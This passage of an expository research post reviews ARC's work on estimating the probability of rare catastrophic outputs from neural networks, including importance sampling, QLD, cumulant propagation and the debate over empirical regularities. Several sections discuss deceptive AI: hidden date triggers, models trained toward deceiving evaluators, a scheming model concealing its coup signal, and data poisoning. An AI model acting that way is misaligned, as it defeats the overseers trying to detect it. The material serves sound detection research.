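Now suppose the trigger arose by accident, because the values of a and b left over from the random initial parameters happen to connect the date to something dangerous. No update built the connection, so E contains no record of it. ARC doesn't want π to list accidents anyway, and leaves small ones to the estimator G_m, which also receives the network's parameters, including a and b. For a circuit this simple, G_m can calculate the distribution of u(x) under D′ and detect that the second term becomes active.

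A large accident is too improbable to worry about. If a catastrophic circuit needs 100 bits of the parameters to be exactly right, random parameters will produce it in a given place with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. The difficult cases are those where a small accident connects two large pieces of machinery that training built. Suppose such a link needs only 20 bits to be right, and a network has a billion places where one could form. Each place has about one chance in a million, so we should expect around a thousand accidental links. Most will connect harmless things or depend on conditions that never occur. An estimator with a small m may treat all these links as noise, including one that matters.

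The estimate can still be reasonable on average. If one training run in a million leaves a dangerous link, an estimator that can't find the link might put the probability of catastrophe in 2032 at one in a million for every network. The true value is zero for nearly all of them and close to one for the network with the link. The train-and-explain conjecture requires more than this. For a context that describes text from 2032, a single sample would almost always expose the dangerous network, so sampling has almost no error, while using the same estimate for every network gives an average squared error of about one in a million. But the conjecture's error bound also averages over contexts, so that estimate could still satisfy it if few contexts resemble 2032 and the output varies enough in the others. Developers who relied on such an estimator would have a fair idea of their overall risk but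 couldn't tell which network to discard.

This reasoning fails if developers choose among many networks. *Competing with sampling* considers a training algorithm that tries many random parameter settings until it finds an unusually unlucky one. E can observe the search and state in π that the result is unlucky, but G has to accept the claim without checking it, because there is no short way to verify it. Ordinary safety testing can have a similar effect. Suppose that one network in a million has a hidden trigger and always passes a test, that 99.9% of the others fail, and that the developers discard every network that fails. About one in a thousand of the networks they keep will then have the trigger. An explanation built from the surviving run alone would miss this thousandfold increase, so E also has to observe the discarded runs.

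## How well do estimators that take a distribution as input work so far?

To test an estimator of small probabilities, researchers need to know the true probabilities. If an event is not too rare, they can measure its probability by running the network on many more inputs than the estimator is allowed to use. Wu and Hilton did this in 2024 for small language models. ARC has since turned to simpler networks, where it can prove some of its results as well as measure them. All of these studies use input distributions with an exact mathematical description, but the estimators differ in how easily they could accept a different distribution.

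### Rare words from small language models

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. Each takes a string of tokens (words or fragments of words), gives every token in a vocabulary of 48,262 a score called a logit, and outputs the token with the highest logit. The rare event is outputting one particular token, t, so the catastrophe detector C only has to check for t.

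They defined eight input distributions. In each, the token at every position is drawn independently, using probabilities specific to that position. One distribution gives strings of hexadecimal characters. Another gives English words in proportion to their frequency, which produces word salad. The most structured one fills in a prompt of the form "A for …, R for …" with random words that start with the right letters, and ends with a random letter and "for".

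To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A token at the bottom of this range came up only about four times, so its measured probability is uncertain by about half. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. Even the most likely targets would come up less than once, on average, in that many random inputs.

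If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the error measure is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

This measure is zero when q = p and depends only on the ratio of q to p. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the measure penalizes underestimates more, which is what one would want when estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

### Searching for inputs that produce the event

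Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, on which the event is more common, and corrects for the change. If an input has probability p(x) on the original distribution and r(x) on the new one, each occurrence of the event counts as p(x)/r(x) instead of 1. Suppose that a model outputs t only when two particular words appear in two particular positions, and each has a chance of one in 10,000, so the event has probability 10⁻⁸. If we raise both chances to 1/2, a quarter of the samples produce the event, and each counts as (10⁻⁴ ÷ 0.5)², or 4 × 10⁻⁸. The average is 10⁻⁸, the correct probability.

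The difficulty is finding a good r. Wu and Hilton tried two methods for finding one. The first, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), keeps the tokens independent and works as follows.

1. Start with the original distribution and draw a batch of 256 inputs.
2. For each position and each token in the vocabulary, use the model's gradient to approximate how much the logit of t would change if that token were in that position.
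3. Make the tokens that raise the logit more likely, and draw the next batch from the new distribution.
4. After 256 batches, average the corrected estimates from all of them.

ITGIS can't represent combinations of tokens. If the logit of t is high only when the last two tokens are the same, no single token in either position is especially helpful. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore weights each whole input by exp((logit of t)/T), where T is an adjustable constant. There are too many possible inputs to compute all their probabilities under this weighting, so the method takes a random walk among them. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to these probabilities in the long run. It discards the early part of the walk and estimates the probability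 of t from the rest.

### Extrapolating from the network's activity

The other two methods don't need to find an input that produces t. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), a simple baseline, measures how far the logit of t is below the highest logit on ordinary random inputs, then uses a formula based on a Gaussian to estimate how often that gap would be zero.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the vector of activity just before the model computes its logits, for n = 65,536 random inputs, and rescales these vectors so that different directions are uncorrelated. It then finds the shortest vector that would make the model output t and splits every recorded vector into a part a along that direction and a remainder b. Applying the presumption of independence to a and b, it combines the a from each input with the b from every input, which gives n² artificial vectors, or about 4.3 billion.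 The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce t. Because the condition for producing t is a set of linear inequalities, QLD can sort the values of a and count the vectors that produce t without checking every pair.

Suppose that t appears when a and b both take unusual values, each with a chance of one in 10,000. About 6.5 of the recorded inputs have an unusual a and about 6.5 have an unusual b, but there is less than one chance in a thousand that any has both. Pairing every recorded a with every recorded b gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and about 43 of them have both unusual values. That fraction is 10⁻⁸, which equals the product of the two chances.

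This works only if a and b are independent and t depends on both. If t depends on a alone, the recombined vectors contain no more examples of t than the original ones, and QLD has no advantage over plain sampling.

### What Wu and Hilton found

The table gives the average error on each distribution for the four-layer model, followed by the averages for all three models. "Best constant" means giving every target the same estimate, chosen to minimize the error. It represents plain sampling, which would nearly always return zero for these targets.

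| Inputs | Best constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal characters | 2.48 | 2.29 | 2.43 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| Capitalized words from code | 2.49 | 2.33 | 2.45 | 2.09 | 2.30 |
| Python tokens, then a colon | 2.93 | 2.73 | 2.44 | 2.13 | 1.17 |
| "if", then Python tokens | 2.65 | 2.54 | 1.83 | 1.84 | 0.93 |
| Someone screaming in capitals | 2.60 | 2.54 | 2.41 | 2.05 | 1.30 |
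| English words | 2.70 | 2.74 | 1.57 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| Spanish tokens | 2.64 | 2.50 | 1.77 | 1.66 | 2.19 |
| "A for …, R for …" | 2.50 | 2.19 | 2.39 | 2.30 | 0.55 |
| **Average, four layers** | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |
| **Average, two layers** | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| **Average, one layer** | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |

On average, importance sampling did best on every model, followed by QLD, with GLD barely ahead of the constant. QLD beat both importance sampling methods in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Spanish tokens on the one-layer model. On the four-layer model, QLD hardly improved on the constant for three of the distributions, and GLD, the crude baseline, did better than QLD on all three.

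ITGIS got worse as the models got deeper, while MHIS did not. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models depending more on combinations of tokens. The "A for …" prompt fits that explanation, since a model has to match the final letter with an earlier one to continue the pattern. On that prompt, ITGIS's error rose from 0.80 with one layer to 2.30 with four, while MHIS's fell from 1.23 to 0.55.

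Even the best results are rough. An estimate has an error of 1.48 if it is about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. Fitting also improved the scores. Wu and Hilton replaced each raw estimate x from QLD, ITGIS and MHIS with axᶜ + b, and chose a, b and c to minimize the error on the other targets from the same distribution. (GLD had its own fitted formula.) Fitting avoids estimates of zero, which would have infinite error, but it requires the true probabilities of many other rare outputs, which nobody would have for real catastrophes.

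QLD uses the same 65,536 runs for every target, an advantage the table doesn't show. The importance sampling methods need a separate search for each target, so 256 targets take about 17 million runs. QLD's reuse of runs gives it a limited resemblance to the explanations ARC wants, which should be built once and then used to answer many questions about a network.

### Each distribution needed new samples

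The methods accept different input distributions, but GLD and QLD draw fresh samples from each one, and the importance sampling methods search again using the new token probabilities. Wu and Hilton also tuned T and fitted a, b and c separately for each distribution. Their experiments therefore test how well the methods estimate a rare probability on a given D′, but do not test whether an explanation built on D would help on D′.

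They used only four of the eight distributions while developing the methods, and finalized the methods before trying them on the other four. The ranking was much the same on both halves, which is evidence that it doesn't depend on the four used in development.

One could use the same data to test transfer by building an explanation from a model's activity on English words, entering the token probabilities for Spanish, and comparing the estimates with the true values that Wu and Hilton already measured. This test would not work for QLD in its current form, because QLD cannot work out how the activity would change with the token probabilities. Rai, Geva and Yao's circuit experiments do transfer explanations between distributions, but they measure typical behaviour rather than rare outputs.

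### A negative result and reasons to continue

Matolcsi reads the 2024 paper, with good reason, as a negative result for ARC's approach. ARC hoped that reasoning about a network's internal activity would give better estimates than searching for inputs, but in these tests it gave worse ones. More computation would not have closed the gap. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its estimates improved but levelled off while still worse than those from importance sampling. With enough samples, an uneven split between a and b stops mattering, so they conclude that the remaining error comes from treating a and b as independent when they are not.

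But QLD is a very simple method that looks at a single layer and makes one independence assumption, so its failure is weak evidence about methods that follow the computation through the whole network. Wu and Hilton also chose targets for which a search could find inputs. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of the probability.

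Their main reason for continuing is that optimizing a model to lower an estimate like QLD's would be a new kind of training. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate means finding bad inputs and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training and fails in the same cases, including when nobody can find the trigger. In his 2025 talk, Hilton still argued that methods that examine a model's internals hold more promise for rare failures than methods that only run it.

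This is a reason to want a better version of QLD, but it is not evidence that one exists. ARC next looked for networks simple enough that a mechanistic estimate could beat sampling.

### Random half-spaces

ARC began with a geometry problem, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. Given k random directions v₁, …, vₖ in n-dimensional space, the problem is to find the probability that another random direction x makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with all of them. Each condition restricts x to a half-space, one side of a flat boundary. If the sign of x is flipped, this is also the probability that a layer of k ReLUs outputs only zeros.

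If the k conditions were independent, the probability that all of them hold would be 2⁻ᵏ. For two directions at an angle of θ degrees, the exact probability is 1/2 − θ/360, which is 1/4 when they are perpendicular and about 0.278 when θ is 80. With many directions, there are corrections for every pair, every group of three and so on, and an exact calculation becomes impractical.

ARC's algorithm processes the directions one at a time, starting with the constant function 1. For each direction, it multiplies the current polynomial by a function that is 1 where that direction's condition holds and 0 elsewhere, then replaces the product with the closest polynomial of low degree. After the last direction, it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. More compute allows a higher degree. ARC reports that the method is competitive with random sampling in theory and in practice, and that versions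 of it work for some related problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

The input x is equally likely to point in any direction, and changing this is harder than it may seem. Suppose the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, so that x = Az, where z is a standard Gaussian vector and A is a matrix. Because v · (Az) = (Aᵀv) · z, this is the same as keeping the old inputs and drawing the directions v from an uneven distribution. In 2025 ARC believed it had solved a special case of that problem, but it had no method for an arbitrary covariance.

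### Random networks

The fullest results so far are for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks that alternate between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying a function such as the ReLU to each unit. Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026; the 2024 paper is by Gabriel Wu), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study MLPs with independent Gaussian weights, as is typical before training. Their algorithm takes the weights of one such network and estimates its average output on standard Gaussian inputs without running the network on any of them.

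The algorithm is cumulant propagation, an extension of covariance propagation that ARC proposed in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third- and higher-order cumulants of a Gaussian are all zero, so these orders measure how a distribution differs from a Gaussian. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K.

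1. It starts with the cumulants of the input. For a standard Gaussian, every variance is 1 and all the other cumulants are zero.
2. When the network multiplies by a matrix, exact formulas give the new cumulants.
3. When the network applies a ReLU, the algorithm approximates the ReLU with a polynomial and calculates the cumulants of the result, dropping most of those above order K.
4. At the output, it returns the mean.

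In step 3, the algorithm fits a separate polynomial for each unit, using its latest estimates of that unit's mean and variance, so the polynomials change when the input distribution does. This avoids the failure of the quadratic approximation discussed earlier, whose coefficients were right for inputs with mean 0 but badly wrong for inputs with mean −6.

The network y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) shows what higher orders add. For independent standard Gaussian inputs, covariance propagation estimated the probability that y > 6 at 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, when the true value is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Let σ be the standard deviation of y, κ₃ its third cumulant, and z the number of standard deviations between the mean and the threshold. Including the third cumulant adds

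κ₃(z² − 1)φ(z)/(6σ³),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Here κ₃ is 0.653, σ is 0.826 and z is 6.3, so the estimate rises to 7.3 × 10⁻⁹. That is nearly fifty times higher, but still too low by a factor of about 1,500.

A network with two units is the worst kind of case for this method. In a wide random network, each unit adds up a large number of small and nearly unrelated contributions, so its input is close to Gaussian and the higher cumulants are small. Wu and colleagues prove that with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Their fastest version needs only about 1/n of the computation that sampling needs for the same accuracy, if the required accuracy is high enough. (The proof covers polynomials in place of ReLUs.)

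They measured the error on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, using 2³⁴ random inputs to get the true averages. With two hidden layers, the fastest versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, counting arithmetic operations. With four, the advantage was usually between 10 and 100 times. With eight, sampling did better than the algorithm with K = 4. The algorithm also did badly in narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants could make the estimate worse. The advantage was smaller in actual running time and sometimes disappeared, partly because the code is not optimized.

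The new algorithm calculates each unit's variance separately from the covariances between units, which earlier versions failed to do. An approximate formula does little harm for the covariances, because they are small in a wide random network. The variances are not small, so the same formula causes an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Without this change and a related correction, the algorithm did worse than sampling.

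Depth remains a serious limitation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows no faster than (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers. With K = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 would multiply this bound by 512, while the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, which runs machine-learning contests, have since organized a competition to find better methods. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promises at least $100,000 in prizes. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contest forum post, entrants have to estimate the average outputs of random networks that are 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, again on standard Gaussian inputs.

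### Rare outputs of random networks

Wu and colleagues also tested low probability estimation by replacing the last layer of ReLUs with units that output 1 if their input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a probability. Cumulant propagation with K = 3 used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. Plain sampling with that many samples does worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below about one in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around two in a million. It was more accurate than the other methods down to nearly two in a hundred million, below which no method did much better than guessing zero.

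The second-best method used sampling to measure the mean, variance and third cumulant just before the last step, and then extrapolated. The best method applied the same formula to the same three quantities but calculated them from the weights, so its smaller error shows that calculating them was more accurate than measuring them. Here, working through the network's structure improved the estimate of a rare event, which QLD did not achieve.

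Two differences make this result harder to compare with the 2024 paper's. The new test did not include importance sampling, which performed best in the old one. It also used squared error relative to the size of the probabilities, which barely distinguishes an estimate of zero (100% error) from one a thousand times too low (99.9% error). The 2024 measure would penalize an estimate that low very heavily.

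### Moving away from the standard Gaussian

Cumulant propagation can take any Gaussian as its input distribution. A Gaussian input with mean μ can be written as μ + Az, where A is a matrix and z is a standard Gaussian vector. The first layer then computes W(μ + Az), or Wμ + (WA)z, so changing the distribution is equivalent to changing the first layer's weights and adding a constant to each unit. Wu and colleagues show how to handle such constants, and one of their experiments starts from a Gaussian in which half of the inputs are copies of the other half.

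But their accuracy guarantee covers only standard Gaussian inputs. Suppose instead that every input from D′ is sv, where v is a fixed vector and s is a standard Gaussian number. Because these networks have no bias terms, each unit's value is one constant times s when s is positive and another constant times s when s is negative. All the contributions a unit adds up depend on the same s, so its distribution does not become close to Gaussian as the network gets wider. The higher cumulants stay large, and dropping them could make the estimates inaccurate.

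This example is extreme, but text and images presumably resemble it somewhat, since a few facts about where an input came from affect most of its parts. The paper's open problems include handling distributions available only as a collection of samples.

### Once training begins

Wu and colleagues tried using their estimates for training in a small experiment. They took a random network with 16 units per layer and trained another with 8 to imitate it. They calculated the average difference between the two networks' outputs by covariance propagation instead of by sampling inputs, and adjusted the weights to reduce it. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation. One possible reason is that the network stops being random as it learns, so the accuracy guarantee no longer applies. Another is that errors in the calculated difference can push the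 weights the same way at every step, whereas errors from random samples tend to cancel.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which summarizes the paper, compares the plan to a proof by induction. The base case is random networks, because training starts from a random network. The inductive step would be to update the estimator's advice after each change to the weights. ARC expects this step to be much harder, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the advice would have to identify them.

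A case where only a high-order cumulant matters is easy to construct. Suppose that twenty units each output +1 or −1, with equal probability, and that the last is always the product of the other nineteen, which are independent. Any nineteen of the twenty are then independent of one another, so a method that tracks cumulants only up to order 19 would treat all twenty as independent. It would give an odd number of −1s a probability of 1/2, although the number of −1s is always even. If a catastrophe happens exactly when that number is odd, the method would estimate its probability as 1/2 when it is actually 0.

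ARC has partly solved the case of a network with one very wide hidden layer and a trained final layer. The explanation in this case is a list of polynomial coefficients. Cumulant propagation may fail here because the largest cumulants are not guaranteed to be the low-order ones. The estimator instead calculates each cumulant of the output as an infinite sum of products of the coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For smaller but still large layers, ARC had made progress by 2025 on identifying which terms it could ignore, but had not finished. The method assumes standard Gaussian inputs, and ARC leaves other input distributions for later work.

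### Trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how hard it is to understand fully trained networks, even when they are tiny and their inputs are simple. The networks in its collection have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC fully understands the 10-parameter network, which handles lists of two numbers. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters, handles lists of three, and is right 98.5% of the time.

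ARC measures how "fully" an explanation accounts for a result using a method it calls surprise accounting. The method adds up, in bits, the surprise of each fact the explanation uses and any surprise that remains in the result. For the 10-parameter network, ARC checked the signs and sizes of parameters (14 bits), made four comparisons between coefficients (4 bits), and found two pairs of coefficients that agreed to about one part in 2¹¹ (22 bits). The total is 40 bits. ARC considers an explanation complete if the total is no more than the amount of selection that training put into the network, and it thinks 40 bits of selection is plausible for this network.

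That explanation went through every region on which the network is linear. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so for larger networks such an explanation would soon contain more bits than the parameters. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and its estimates of the accuracy were then roughly as efficient as sampling.

Neither approach has been enough for the 432-parameter network, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. ARC can describe 5 of its 16 neurons. ARC extended the same idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it has not yet matched most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one. The small errors in ARC's descriptions also add up, and ARC has no account of their combined effect.

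Sampling is hard to beat here because it takes so little compute. Running this network once takes about 3,000 multiplications, so a laptop can run it on 10,000 random lists in well under a second, which measures the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to match that with a mechanistic estimate. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the estimate's error over many altered versions of the network.

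Scaling up the standard Gaussian inputs behind these accuracy figures wouldn't change the figures. Like the random MLPs, these networks have no added constants, so multiplying every number in a list by 100 multiplies all the outputs by 100 and leaves the answer the same. Subtracting 5 from every number doesn't change which one is second-largest, but it makes nearly all of them negative. The neuron that holds approximately the maximum of zero and the earlier numbers would then stay close to zero on almost every list. ARC's description is enough to work this out without new samples. Whether the network would still find the second-largest number depends largely on the eleven neurons that ARC can't yet describe.

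## Where does the description of a real-world distribution come from?

The estimators described so far received inputs whose distribution can be fully specified, such as standard Gaussian vectors or strings of independent tokens. An estimator that takes D′ as an argument also needs a full specification, and nobody has one for the inputs that matter most. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View* describes those inputs as "plausible inputs for GPT-6". A developer may have many examples from such a distribution but has no formula for it, and if the question is about 2032, the developer has no examples either.

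### Facts that nobody can derive from the network

GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies in American political history, and no analysis of GPT-2's parameters would recover it, because they contain only the association between the two words. Researchers at ARC call such a fact an empirical regularity, meaning a fact about the data that one has to learn from samples.

This regularity is easy for an estimator to handle because the network has learned it too. Estimation is harder when it depends on a regularity that the network may not have learned. In an example from Matolcsi, an explanation shows that a network behaves catastrophically whenever a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind at once. (The names are placeholders, since ARC expects the real properties to be ones people have no words for.) We have enough computation to run the network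 on 10,000 prompts, and each property appears in two of them. The task is to estimate the probability that a prompt has all three.

If the properties are independent, the answer is

(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹².

If the three properties always occur together, the probability of a catastrophe is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times as high as if they were independent. If no prompt can have all three, it is zero. Over a billion prompts, the chance of even one catastrophe is less than 1% if the properties are independent, but about 200,000 catastrophes are expected if they always occur together.

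If the same two sampled prompts had all three properties, independence would be very hard to believe. But if the six sightings came from six different prompts, that would be only weak evidence for independence. Even if prompts with all three properties had a probability of one in 10,000, which is over 12 million times the estimate from independence, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in 10,000 samples.

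The network's parameters may not determine how often the three properties occur together in real prompts. They determine what the network does with a prompt that has all three, but how often people write such prompts depends on the people, and the same network could serve polite customers or hostile ones. The network may have learned something about the overlap, because a model predicts text slightly better if it assigns a higher probability to unkind sentences after untrue ones. ARC would want π to include anything the network has learned about this, but a network can detect each property without representing how often they occur together.

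### Samples for the data, deduction for the network

ARC's answer in 2026 is the division of work mentioned earlier. Samples supply the facts about the data, and only the analysis of the network has to be mechanistic. *A Mike's-Eye View* gives the example of how often people ask a chatbot for homework help and how often they ask for relationship advice. These frequencies can't be deduced, so someone has to count actual requests.

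This seems to break ARC's rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC's justification is that the rule is needed because gradient descent has pushed the network's parameters very hard toward behaviour that looks good to its evaluators, and may have pushed them toward deceiving those evaluators, so good observed behaviour could be misleading. Nothing comparable has shaped how often students want help with homework. ARC makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants misleading examples in the training data.

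The earlier worry about the value of a queen applies here too, because an explanation that accepts "Obama follows Barack" as a bare fact might also accept "the network behaves nicely whenever we ask it to". ARC replied to Matolcsi in 2026 that it doesn't need to draw a line between the two, because it prefers simpler facts. Very few parameters are needed to represent the association between the two names. The claim about nice behaviour is about as complicated as the whole network, because stating it requires specifying the network. As a hypothesis about the data, it would mean that prompts are drawn at random and redrawn whenever this network would respond badly. No reasonable learning method would arrive at that hypothesis. ARC hopes instead to find an enormous collection of simple facts that, together with the network itself, imply that it performs well.

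If someone picks a function f at random and trains a network on pairs of x and f(x), the pairs have no shorter description than f itself. ARC doesn't expect such cases to matter for dangerous systems, because a system has to do interesting internal work, such as planning and inference, before it can be misaligned in a worrying way. When a system does such work, ARC thinks one can separate that work from a smaller hypothesis about the data. ARC has not yet tried this on a real network.

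I find that the argument about complexity deals well with deception.

Rare events are a separate difficulty because even a fair sample can leave their frequency uncertain. The 10,000 prompts in Matolcsi's example are a fair sample, but the frequency could still be anywhere between zero and about one in 10,000.

More data can help where it is easy to collect. A developer with a billion logged prompts and a quick classifier for each property would find each property about 200,000 times, which is plenty for measuring the overlap. But this method needs a quick classifier for every property the explanation identifies inside the network, and the logs cover only the kinds of prompt that people have already sent.

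### A Gaussian with an unknown mean

According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, learning a distribution from samples probably makes sense only with a prior, which is an assumption about which distributions are possible and how likely each one is. The earlier example of a Gaussian with known variance and unknown mean shows how much such an assumption can help.

Let x have the distribution N(μ, 1), a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1, and let the output be catastrophic exactly when x exceeds 7. Suppose that 10,000 samples average 0. The standard error of that average is 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The fitted Gaussian gives

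Pr(x > 7) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹².

Moving the mean by 0.01 changes this probability by about 7% (0.01 × φ(7)/Pr(x > 7), where φ is the standard Gaussian density). Estimating the probability this accurately by counting catastrophes directly would require about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ samples.

With many samples, fitting the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 is never worse than averaging the network's outputs. Let f(x) be the output, μ the mean and T the number of samples. The squared error of the sample average is Var(f)/T. The squared error of the fitted estimate is roughly (dE[f]/dμ)²/T, because an error in the fitted mean affects the estimate only as far as the average output depends on μ. This derivative equals the covariance of f(x) and x, and x has variance 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the derivative's square is at most Var(f). In the example, fitting the mean is about 15 billion times as efficient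 as averaging the outputs.

If the variance is also unknown, estimating both it and the mean from the same 10,000 samples raises the typical error from 7% to about 36%, which would still be excellent for an estimate of a one-in-a-trillion event.

All of this depends on x being Gaussian. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails because its density falls exponentially with the distance from the mean instead of with the square of that distance. With the same mean and variance, it gives x > 7 a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, twenty million times the Gaussian probability.

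| Distribution of x (mean 0) | Pr(x > 7) | Chance that 10,000 samples reveal that x is not Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | Does not apply |
| Laplace, variance 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Almost certain |
| Gaussian, except that one input in 100,000 equals 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | About 10% |

A careful statistician would notice that the Laplace distribution isn't Gaussian, because about 35 of the 10,000 samples would be more than 4 away from the mean, where a Gaussian would put one at most. The distribution in the last row is harder to detect, because nine times out of ten the samples include none of the unusual inputs and look Gaussian. The fitted estimate is then too low by a factor of nearly eight million. We can check the assumed shape only where samples fall, and the catastrophe occurs further from the mean.

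Gaussian Logit Difference, the simple baseline that ARC tested on language models, extrapolates from a fitted Gaussian in the same way. This may be why it barely improved on a constant estimate.

ARC suggests richer priors for realistic data. One is a Gaussian whose covariances follow a power law. Another is the output of a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into data in many small steps, with its parameters drawn at random. These priors can match much more of what the samples contain. But if the rare combination that matters never appears in the samples, its estimated probability still comes from the prior.

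### Knowing the inputs as well as the model does

ARC has also argued, in its post on tail risk, that its estimates don't have to be right about the world. It is enough to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does. A deceptive system can't plan to wait for an opportunity unless it expects one to come. If it knows that it will meet some input on which it would act catastrophically, the estimate has to include that knowledge.

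Matolcsi considers this a reasonable position, but points out that it gives up on predicting accidents. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became hostile toward some users. A developer would like to know how often a new model will do the same, and Matolcsi expects that in most cases the model has no information about this. In the three-property example, if the network has learned nothing about the overlap, an estimate of 8 × 10⁻¹² meets ARC's standard even when the true probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴.

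Matolcsi's other objection is that nobody has said what "knows" means here. He tried to understand it while at ARC and says he still can't explain it. On one reading, a model "knows" whatever expectations training built into it because they improved its performance. People at ARC sometimes call this what "SGD (stochastic gradient descent) knows". Matolcsi could not work out what SGD would "know" about, for example, the chance that a chatbot's 100-word answer ends with a threat to kill the user.

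On a more straightforward reading, the relevant knowledge is the probability that a scheming model assigns to its signal for a coup, which the model has strong reason to hide. ARC has long worked on the problem of finding out what a model believes when it won't report honestly, which it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Matolcsi doesn't see how low probability estimation would help with this. The belief is present in the network's activity on the one occasion when it plans, so following a whole distribution of inputs through the layers seems to be the wrong way to find it. ARC had already written in the post on tail risk that its standard is closely related to ELK.

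The same post suggests matching the training process instead of the trained system, which avoids talking about beliefs. Its example is a network that acts catastrophically when its input, a string of random bits, satisfies a long logical formula. If the formula has 100 conditions and each holds for seven-eighths of inputs, treating them as independent gives a probability of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Calculating the true probability may be infeasible, but this is a sensible estimate for a formula chosen at random. If training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, the estimate could be far too low. But the training process would then have had the information needed to select the formula, so a parallel process with similar resources could use that information to correct the estimate.

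ARC's 2026 reply to Matolcsi applies this idea to data. ARC would learn the facts about the environment needed to predict the network's loss, and score them by how well they predict intermediate quantities. The network learned by lowering that same loss, so ARC expects these facts to cover at least everything the network could have learned about its environment. Choosing the facts still involves capacity allocation.

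This is an improvement because it replaces an undefined notion of knowledge with something researchers could try to measure. But it covers facts better than conclusions. The post on tail risk describes a hypothetical system that predicts the future from "arcane sociological principles" and waits for a moment that its overseers don't foresee. The estimator might have every fact the system used and still not draw the same conclusion. An ideal π would describe the reasoning behind the prediction, but the estimator would then have to apply that reasoning to the right question, which is at least partly the ELK problem again.

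### Letting another network define the inputs

A generative network fed with random noise, like the samplers described earlier, gives a precise D′. Wu and Hilton propose using one to go beyond input distributions with independent tokens. Gaussian Logit Difference and Quadratic Logit Decomposition would work on such inputs unchanged, but the importance sampling methods would need some adaptation.

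The same trick can make the event precise. Wu and Hilton suggest defining "the model writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, when given the model's output and asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its response with "YES". The probability of catastrophe is then a mathematical quantity with an exact value that depends only on the networks involved and the distribution of the noise.

Matolcsi objected that the generator had to learn from real data. Its parameters contain "Obama follows Barack" and millions of similar facts, so anyone explaining the whole calculation now has to deal with them there. A commenter suggested building an explanation of the generator while it trains, which would add little computation to the training. Matolcsi replied that this only moves the problem, because at some point researchers have to explain a network that learned from real data.

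Hilton had argued that a formal framework for explaining neural networks would be valuable even without a solution for empirical regularities. But after talking to others, he conceded in the same discussion that Matolcsi was basically right, because any model realistic enough to raise alignment problems will have learned from real data. The only application they could think of that might avoid the issue was low probability estimation with a formally defined distribution and a formally defined catastrophe, and they did not find it especially compelling. The network would still have learned from real data, so researchers would have to give up on explaining its whole training loss and explain only what bears on the formally defined catastrophe. Even that explanation might need empirical regularities, and the results would be less useful because they would cover only formal distributions and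 events.

Hilton thought the problem of empirical regularities was no harder than the rest of ARC's work, and expected it to become much more concrete once ARC had explanations to experiment with. But he had come to think that ARC should, to some extent, work on this problem alongside the rest.

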